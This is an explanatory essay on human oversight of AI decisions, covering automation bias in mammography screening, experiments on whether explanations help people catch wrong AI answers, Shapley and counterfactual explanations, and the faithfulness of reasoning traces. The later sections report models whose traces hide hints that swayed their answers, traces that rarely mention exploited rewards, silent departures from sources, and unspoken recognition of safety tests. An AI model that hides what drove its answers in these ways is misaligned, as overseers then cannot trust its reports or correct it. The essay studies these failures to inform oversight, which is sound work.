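The radiologists often overrode the AI's warnings. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives figures for the first 80,000 women. The AI flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of them had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, even though their instructions leaned towards recall. Recalling them too could have added up to 301 false alarms to the 617 that the AI group already had. Some of the 301 may have had cancer, so we cannot tell how many of these overrides were wrong.

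The trial showed that dividing the work this way between radiologists and AI was better than the usual arrangement, in which pairs of radiologists work without AI. It never tested the AI alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the AI's own judgement. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains, without randomisation, in screening programmes in Denmark and Germany. In Germany, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women while the recall rate stayed about the same.

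### What separates the successes from the failures?

Having information besides the AI's output probably helps overseers catch errors. The hotline staff had the caller's account. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI no details that the professionals lacked, so the professionals had no private knowledge they could use to improve on the generic AI. But this information is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had the whole case and could look things up, yet faulty advice still misled them. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also combined their own evidence badly with the AI's.

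Skill has somewhat better support, since the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. Nearly all the Swedish radiologists had more than five years' experience. But experience can also make people complacent or overconfident. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which more experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both used a high-quality AI. None of these studies could assign experience at random, so the differences may be partly due to something else, such as confidence.

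More time per case does not explain the pattern. The physicians had over 12 minutes for each case, while Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. A trained radiologist may need only a quick look at a familiar kind of image, while a written diagnosis takes longer. These studies did not vary the time, so they cannot show how much worse the Swedish radiologists would have done with 30 seconds, or how much better the physicians would have done with half an hour.

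The evidence on incentives is also indirect. The hiring and banking professionals overrode the AI even though doing so cost them money, so paying for good results did not make them use it well. They did not learn during the task which of their choices were right, whereas the Swedish radiologists could learn from the tests on women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have increased the radiologists' trust in the AI and helped them use it better. The AI group's lead in cancers detected rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, which fits this explanation but could also be due to chance.

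The Swedish researchers also planned for automation bias. They showed radiologists the risk scores to create what Hernström and colleagues call "a beneficial bias", meaning more suspicion of high-risk images and less of low-risk ones. Radiologists saw the marks after forming their own view. This may have protected them from following a wrong mark, but every radiologist in the AI group worked this way, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of delaying the marks.

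A randomised trial suggests that directing an overseer's attention can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. If the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would also see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

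## Do explanations help overseers tell right from wrong answers?

An explanation can make an overseer accept more of a system's advice, or it can help her better tell good advice from bad. Studies often mix up these effects because either can increase the number of correct decisions.

Suppose a caseworker receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right. She accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, so she can't tell them apart, and 62 of her decisions are correct. The office then adds a fluent paragraph of reasons to each recommendation, and she accepts 90% of both kinds. Now 74 of her decisions are correct, but she is no better at spotting a bad recommendation, and she would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything without reading it.

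We can separate the two effects by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers the caseworker accepts from the percentage of right answers she accepts. This gap is zero before and after the change. It grows only if she gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Few experiments measure whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for such studies and found only 22 that met their criteria. They excluded several others that measured only accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people rather than professionals.

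### From persuasion to the cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because if an AI is much better, anything that makes people follow it will raise their accuracy. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing how confident the AI was. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

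Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think first, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people then accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. So this method, too, may have changed how much advice people accepted more than how well they judged it.

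Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people decide whether an explanation is worth checking by weighing the effort against the benefit. As in the earlier calculation about penalties, let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong and *A* the cost to her of accepting a wrong one. If a check costs her *k* and would reveal any error, it is worth making only if

*pA* > *k*.

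Suppose 5% of scores are wrong and each missed error gives the caseworker three hours of extra work later. A check then saves her nine minutes on average. If she has to reread the whole file, which takes 20 minutes, she will accept the score. If the explanation points to an undeclared payslip on page 12, she will check, because looking at that page takes only two minutes. An explanation that reads "income pattern inconsistent with declared circumstances" gives her a reason to feel confident in the score, but she still needs 20 minutes to check it.

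Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. On harder ones, where working alone took more effort, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to understand or when a correct answer paid more.

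This may explain the earlier failures. To check an explanation of why a beer review is positive, a person has to read the review, and by then she has done the task herself. Anyone can verify the correct exit from a maze, but decisions about loans or benefit claims can rarely be verified this way.

### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

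The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a justification that another model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
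|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided justifications make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results for traces don't fit this claim well. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones (the paper's precision and recall figures imply 53% with the answer alone and 55% with the trace). The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as with arguments for and against. The claim fits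 one-sided justifications somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust". The group that saw only the answer did worst on this measure, although the paper's discussion says that traces and justifications increase false trust. People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and every kind of explanation seemed to help at least a little.

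The people who saw arguments for and against accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as those who saw only the answer, so they were not simply more sceptical. But more of the answers they accepted were right.

However, the difference between 54% and 47% could easily be due to chance, because each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if these judgments were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. Judgments by the same person are probably not independent, which adds to the uncertainty. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

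The best format also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and people accept answers at the rates in the table. With arguments for and against, they would accept 23 wrong answers and reject 307 right ones. With traces, they would accept 27 wrong answers and reject 238 right ones. Even if people accepted more answers from such a reliable system, an argument against every answer might help them catch too few extra wrong answers to justify the extra right ones they reject.

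Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided justification as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the justification after the fact. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

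### Used cars and fact-checks

Two other 2026 experiments tested explanations on more ordinary decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people, none of them car dealers, whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, and the verdict of an AI that was right three times in four. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

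With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of right verdicts, up from 69.9%. They rejected 37.7% of wrong verdicts, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts grew from about 10 points to 12, but the researchers found no reliable sign that explanations helped people tell right from wrong. The share of correct decisions still rose by about three percentage points, because people accepted more verdicts and most verdicts were right. The most successful group was correct in 67% of its decisions, while accepting every verdict would have made it correct in 75%.

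Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it helps to see how the advice was put together. Some participants saw the overall verdict along with one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. People nevertheless treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who could see this accepted right advice more often than those who could not (80.0% versus 70.8%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). Seeing the two verdicts disagree changed almost nothing.

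Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The participants never learned which of their decisions were correct, so they could not discover that agreement between the verdicts was no sign that they were right. In a real system, disagreement might be a useful warning, but the participants did not act on it.

The fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), produced a much larger gap. It gave 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from an AI that was right half the time. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict that quoted or summarised the evidence. A second group saw which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two documents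 behind each verdict without leaving the page.

The gap was 37 points with no explanation, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the uncertainty, and none of these differences was significant. The explanations did change how much evidence people opened. Without one, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the reading, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

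Participants named the evidence as the basis for their decisions more often than anything else. However, Warren and colleagues gave every group the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. Choosing to do more research also doesn't show that a participant noticed a mistake, because someone who was merely unsure would make the same choice.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

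These results best fit the idea that an explanation helps when it makes the conclusion easier to check, and otherwise mostly persuades people to accept it. For example, a fact-checker who is given a quotation can open the document and see whether it contains the sentence, but a buyer who reads that a car's mileage is low for its age still can't easily tell whether €9,000 is a reasonable price.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first half of the account in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They showed people ten statements about visitors to a shopping website, such as how many times more visits came from one country than from another. One group saw only the statements. Another also saw the computer code behind them and its results. A third saw each statement linked to the steps of its calculation in plain form, such as which visitors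 the system had selected and what it had counted. The experiment with errors had 90 participants, and four of the ten statements were wrong. People rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Shown with the statement | Average rating of right statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Code and its results | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Linked steps | 2.8 | −2.2 |

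People who saw nothing else rated the wrong statements higher than the right ones. The linked steps had a very large effect, but the software had already marked the errors in red, so people who saw the steps were partly just reading which parts it had marked wrong. There would be little need for an overseer to find errors if a system could reliably mark its own.

The code carried no such marks, so it is a fairer test of the account. Seeing it lowered people's ratings of wrong statements and raised their ratings of right ones, even though about half of them had little or no coding experience. A person who can't program may still be able to compare the "2,000 times" in a statement with the 1,844 that the code calculated. But Law and colleagues measured only ratings, and people do not always act on what they believe.

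Short reasoning can also be easy to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in solutions that averaged about four steps and showed them in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on only 7.7% of the correct solutions. When solutions began with a plan and then carried it out, people found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with the plan. Each person checked only one solution per format for errors, so each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgments.

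Real reasoning traces can be far longer than four steps. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people complained that long traces were repetitive and had no summary. Some searched the web to verify a step, in which case the trace may have saved them little work.

People may also stop checking the reasoning once they agree with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with and trusted an answer more detected fewer errors in the reasoning behind it. Missing the errors could also explain the higher trust, since someone who misses an error has no reason to trust the answer less.

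### Results that do not fit

An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can be worse than no explanation. In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. A few apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the calculation were less likely to correct these large mistakes.

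The likely reason is that the workings drew people's attention away from the apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. This result fits the cost-of-checking account if the effort of checking includes reading the explanation. For example, a caseworker who spends all of her nine minutes on a chart of 315 inputs has no time left to read the claimant's letter.

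In the exam experiment, people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This is harder to explain, because someone who can't solve a difficult physics problem should also find a full trace hard to check, so the traces should mainly have persuaded people. They may have treated a confused trace as a warning without checking any of its steps, which would explain why they judged answers better when they found the trace unhelpful. If so, an explanation can also help by showing that the system had trouble with the problem, which the account leaves out. The gap was smaller with summaries than with full traces, perhaps because a tidy summary hides signs of trouble, but this difference could also be due to chance.

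Arguments for and against an answer may make it easier to check by directing the overseer to where she should look, but they don't always. If a caseworker is reviewing a fraud score, she can verify in a minute the counterargument that "the income figure is 14 months old." The counterargument that "some claimants with this profile are honest" gives her nothing to check, because it is true of every claim she sees.

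Earlier evidence for showing both sides is mixed. In a pilot with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported each verdict. This misled people less often than highlighting only the words that supported the AI's choice, but they did worse overall. A later version, which showed the other side only when the AI was unsure, did not significantly improve accuracy. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed dropping the AI's recommendation and showing only the evidence for and against each option. People would then have no conclusion to defer to, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

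A more general weakness is that, outside the maze experiments, the researchers did not set or measure how much effort checking took. This makes it easy to decide afterwards that a helpful explanation must have taken little effort to check. The structured formats that did badly in the error-finding study were supposed to make reasoning easier to follow, and many people thought they did. To test the account properly, a researcher would measure how long people take to verify an answer with and without each explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will help.

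### Is an explanation enough to satisfy the law?

The AI Act's reference to interpretation tools and the US independent-review test for medical software both rest on something close to the assumption that overseers who receive an explanation can judge the output. These experiments give lawmakers and regulators little reason to treat an explanation as proof that they can, because even a clear and popular explanation can lead people to accept more wrong answers.

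User satisfaction is weak evidence for the same reason. In the exam experiment, 83% of the people who read one-sided justifications found them helpful, but this group accepted more wrong answers than any other. It would be more informative for a provider to report how many wrong outputs people reject with and without the explanation, and how many right ones they reject by mistake.

Laws that require giving reasons to the affected person have a better justification. Nadia could check "time in current job" from memory, while the loan officer might have to call Nadia's employer. A copy of the notice therefore doesn't give the officer the same protection against a mistake, unless the officer can also see the recorded starting date and the document it came from.

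## Can AI systems say truthfully how they reached a conclusion?

An overseer can confirm every fact in an explanation and still be misled about how the system reached its conclusion. For example, the explanation for the fraud score pointed to an undeclared payslip on page 12, and the caseworker found the payslip and stopped the payments. But perhaps the model never used the payslip and scored the claim high because of the claimant's neighbourhood. If so, she may still have decided this claim correctly, but she now has more confidence in a score that would be just as high for an honest claimant in the same neighbourhood.

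A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. For scoring models, software can calculate explanations from the model itself, and the main danger is that people read too much into them. Language models generate explanations the same way they generate any other text, so an explanation can be fluent but false.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Shapley attributions are among the most popular explanations of scoring models. They divide the difference between a person's score and a baseline, usually the average score, among the facts used to calculate the person's score. The software starts from the baseline, adds the facts one at a time and measures how much each changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each fact's effect. The method is based on the economist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proposal for dividing the gains from joint work among the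 participants.

Suppose a lender's baseline risk score is 30. High debt alone raises it to 50, a missed payment alone raises it to 40, and both together raise it to 80.

| Order | Points added by the debt | Points added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 (from 30 to 50) | 30 (from 50 to 80) |
| Missed payment first | 40 (from 40 to 80) | 10 (from 30 to 40) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

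An applicant with high debt and a missed payment gets the explanation "high debt +30, missed payment +20". These figures add up to the 50 points between 30 and 80, but they don't show how the model combines the two facts. On their own, high debt would add only 20 points and a missed payment only 10. The model adds the other 20 points only when the two occur together, and the explanation method splits them equally.

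This can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 55, and the loan officer learns that the missed payment was a bank's mistake. She subtracts its 20 points, gets 60 and refuses the loan. If she had run the model without the missed payment, it would have given 50, and she would have approved the loan.

Ten facts have 3.6 million possible orders, so the software often has to estimate the average. The model also needs a value for every fact, so SHAP, the common version of the method, fills the gaps with values from other people. This can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

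Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a model that predicts heart disease. Her patient is 43, and his age contributes −0.22 to the prediction. A chart of other patients shows that age contributes more the older they are, so she concludes that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if he were older. In one of the paper's examples, it would predict a lower risk, because a change in age can also alter the contributions of other facts, which the chart doesn't show. If ten more years raised the contribution of age by 0.2 but lowered that of chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the prediction would fall by 0.1.

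The doctor can trust the chart if the model only adds up a separate amount for each fact, as Nadia's scorecard did. For other models, Günther and colleagues propose adding lines to the chart that show how much the prediction really changes when age changes, for this patient and the 50 most similar ones. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the chart this way.

### What would have changed the decision

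A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "we would have approved your loan if your debt had been below €8,000". The provider can verify it by running the model on the changed inputs, and the applicant does not need to know the formula. But several counterfactuals are usually true, and somebody has to choose which to give.

The applicant with a score of 80 shows how much depends on the lender's cut-off:

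| Lender refuses scores above | What would have led to approval |
|---|---|
| 60 | Low debt, or no missed payment |
| 45 | Low debt |
| 35 | Low debt and no missed payment |

The model is the same in every row. With a cut-off of 60, a lender that mentions only the debt gives a true explanation, but the applicant may then spend two years paying off her debt when she could have had the record of the missed payment corrected in a week.

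The advice can also have hidden conditions, as it did for the applicant who was told that $14,000 would have been enough. In a simple model that Günther and colleagues trained on old German credit data, an applicant without savings would get the loan if she saved 100 Deutschmarks. She would still get it if she saved more, but she might not if she also opened a checking account.

Methods can disagree even when each calculates correctly. Adding each fact to the baseline separately credits the debt with 20 points and the missed payment with 10. Removing each fact from the applicant's full record instead gives 40 and 30, and the Shapley method gives 30 and 20. The debt comes first each time, but in a model with more facts the order can change too, just as Nadia's main reason for refusal depended on whom the lender compared her with. A provider that is free to choose the method can pick the one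 that gives the most presentable reasons. Günther and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate both kinds of explanation by the way they build the model.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. An explanation of a complex model is a second, simpler model. If it always matched the original, the organisation could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. This objection applies less to Shapley attributions because they always add up to the model's score, but the loan officer's mistake shows that they can still mislead people about what the model would do with a corrected record.

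Rudin, for example, compares COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case, with a model that has three rules. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. If the court had used it, Loomis could have checked in a minute whether the rules applied to him, and his lawyer could have argued about whether they were fair.

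Rudin's case for simple models is much stronger for tables of meaningful facts, such as income, debts and earlier convictions, than for images and free text. She thinks many different models usually fit such tables about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. The usual objection, that complex models are more accurate, is plainly right for images and free text, since nobody can write a short list of rules for finding a fracture in the pixels of an X-ray.

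If the simple model is less accurate, the lender has to weigh that loss against the extra errors its staff can correct when they can read the model. Suppose a complex model makes 800 errors on 10,000 applicants and a readable one makes 900. The readable model leads to fewer mistakes overall only if it helps loan officers correct over 100 more errors, after subtracting any additional correct decisions they wrongly override. It may not, since people in the apartment-price experiments corrected large mistakes less often when they could see the model's workings. But a readable model also lets the lender tell every refused applicant the true reasons for the refusal, which may be worth some loss of accuracy.

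### Why a reasoning trace can be false

Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the claimant's whole file and drafts a recommendation. The model's reasoning trace looks like a record of how it reached the recommendation.

A model's reasoning trace is not necessarily an accurate record of how it reached its answer. A language model produces its answer from all the text before it, which includes both the trace and the prompt (here, the instructions and the file). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two ways that information in the prompt can affect the answer. It can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can influence the answer directly. For example, a colleague's note in the file that reads "probably fraud" could push the model towards stopping the payments while the trace discusses only bank statements.

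*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task. In other cases, a model may keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. If this holds in a benefits office, a trace that works out twelve months of entitlement deserves more trust than one that explains why a claimant seems dishonest. The caseworker can also check the calculation more easily herself.

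### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers cannot look up the true reasons for a language model's answer, so they test its explanations by giving it a known reason to change its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint.

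Anthropic used this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is truthful. When training with rewards led a model to exploit such hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

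Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose developers publish their weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
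|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question names this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints at the top of the table most resemble what a model would find in an office file, which nearly always contains a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision. If such an opinion changed 100 recommendations, 46 of the traces would fail to acknowledge it, at the rate for the professor's opinion. Exam questions are very different from benefit claims, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

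DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the difference between the studies doesn't show that models became more honest. Young attributes the increase to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate depends heavily on that definition. Young's main figures come from an AI judge that decided whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which began with a search for key phrases, put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A trace might mention the hint without acknowledging its influence, for example by naming the professor, presenting the reasoning as independent and then reaching the professor's answer by a bad argument. A caseworker who reads such a trace still learns that the file contains an opinion to be wary of.

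Young also ran each version of a question only once. Some models may have switched to the suggested answer by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

A newer test, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), examined what models wrote when given a source document to follow. Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its traces on sources the paper classes as opposing. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful. Suppose the caseworker asked for a summary of a doctor's letter. A trace like Claude's would show her that the model had substituted its own judgement, but only if she knew it had been told to summarise. An auditor who saw the trace without the instruction might think the model had acted responsibly.

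### Incomplete or false?

A trace that leaves out a hint is not necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's internal calculation is spread over a huge number of operations, so no short text could include everything that mattered.

They ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. In another, they altered the model to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, over half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests. Most of this work used small models, but Zaman and Srivastava report similar results for larger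 ones.

They also found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Suppose the trace reads "regular transfers from a company suggest that the claimant is working". The colleague's note may have led the model to interpret the transfers this way, and that interpretation may have led to the recommendation. The trace is useful to the caseworker because she can ask the claimant about the transfers, but she doesn't learn from it that, without the note, the model might have taken them for a pension.

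Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and found that, with the professor hint, Google's small Gemma model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a caseworker normally sees only one trace. For two of the three kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

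So a trace can be good evidence of what a model considered but poor evidence of what it did not. The caseworker has a reason to investigate if the trace mentions the claimant's nationality, but she cannot conclude that nationality played no part just because the trace leaves it out.

### What reaches the overseer's screen

The caseworker may never see the trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of their models' traces. Even if a trace is faithful, its summary can leave out the sentence that mentions the colleague's note.

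The final answer contains even less. Young counted key words and found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just be giving short answers, since nobody asked them to list their influences. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of what she could have learned from the trace.

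Traces may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Young studied older models, so the results may be too optimistic about the newest systems.

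### Testing an explanation by changing the input

An organisation can change the input and see whether the output changes, instead of trusting an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a piece of code that picked a random number from 2 to 11. The code's two settings had the misleading names "max" and "min", and the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the settings "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors.

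The benefits office could run the file 30 times with the colleague's note and 30 times without it. If the model recommends stopping the payments 26 times with the note and once without it, the note affected the recommendation, whatever the trace contains. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars. That is cheap enough for a disputed claim, though perhaps not for every claim.

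The test can mislead because an edit may change several things at once, and some outputs change after trivial rewording. It can also miss a fact's influence when another fact has the same effect. If the file contains two notes that each read "probably fraud", removing either one may change nothing, even though together they decided the outcome.

It would be easier to ask the model what would have changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer such questions about themselves, and the models' predictions improved substantially. But when the researchers trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. They therefore found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. They ran this comparison only on two small models, and earlier studies disagree, so larger models may have such access. Until someone shows that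 they do, a model's account of itself deserves about as much trust as a well-informed outsider's guess.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to avoid self-reports by studying the numbers a model computes internally. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn these numbers into text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the language model describes the numbers, and another copy tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

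The method can find things that a trace leaves out. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations before releasing it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in ten of them, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, but that in most of the evaluations the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

A description shows at best that a concept was present. To show that the concept affected the answer, researchers have to change something inside the model. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes another Anthropic method, which researchers used to replace the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. That change is much stronger evidence than a description that the model used the concept of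 a spider to reach its original answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that only read a model's internal activity help to explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's response. None of the three tools, which included natural language autoencoders, improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A caseworker with such a tool might learn that the model had represented both "neighbourhood" and "fraud", but not whether one had led to the other. The same kinds of tools have done better at exposing strange behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

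In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work, which had proved difficult, to safety research that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating models' internal activity into text was proving feasible, and Anthropic was already using tools that did this to monitor its models, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

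Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is less pessimistic about full explanations. He maintains that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames earlier failures largely on weak tools and on flaws in the design of older networks. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, someone explaining a benefit decision must still work out how the neurons combined to produce it, and then put the result in terms a caseworker can use.

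### What an organisation can record instead

An organisation can keep a good deal of evidence about a decision without asking the system to explain itself:

- the inputs, including the instructions and the file exactly as the model received them
- the documents that the system retrieved
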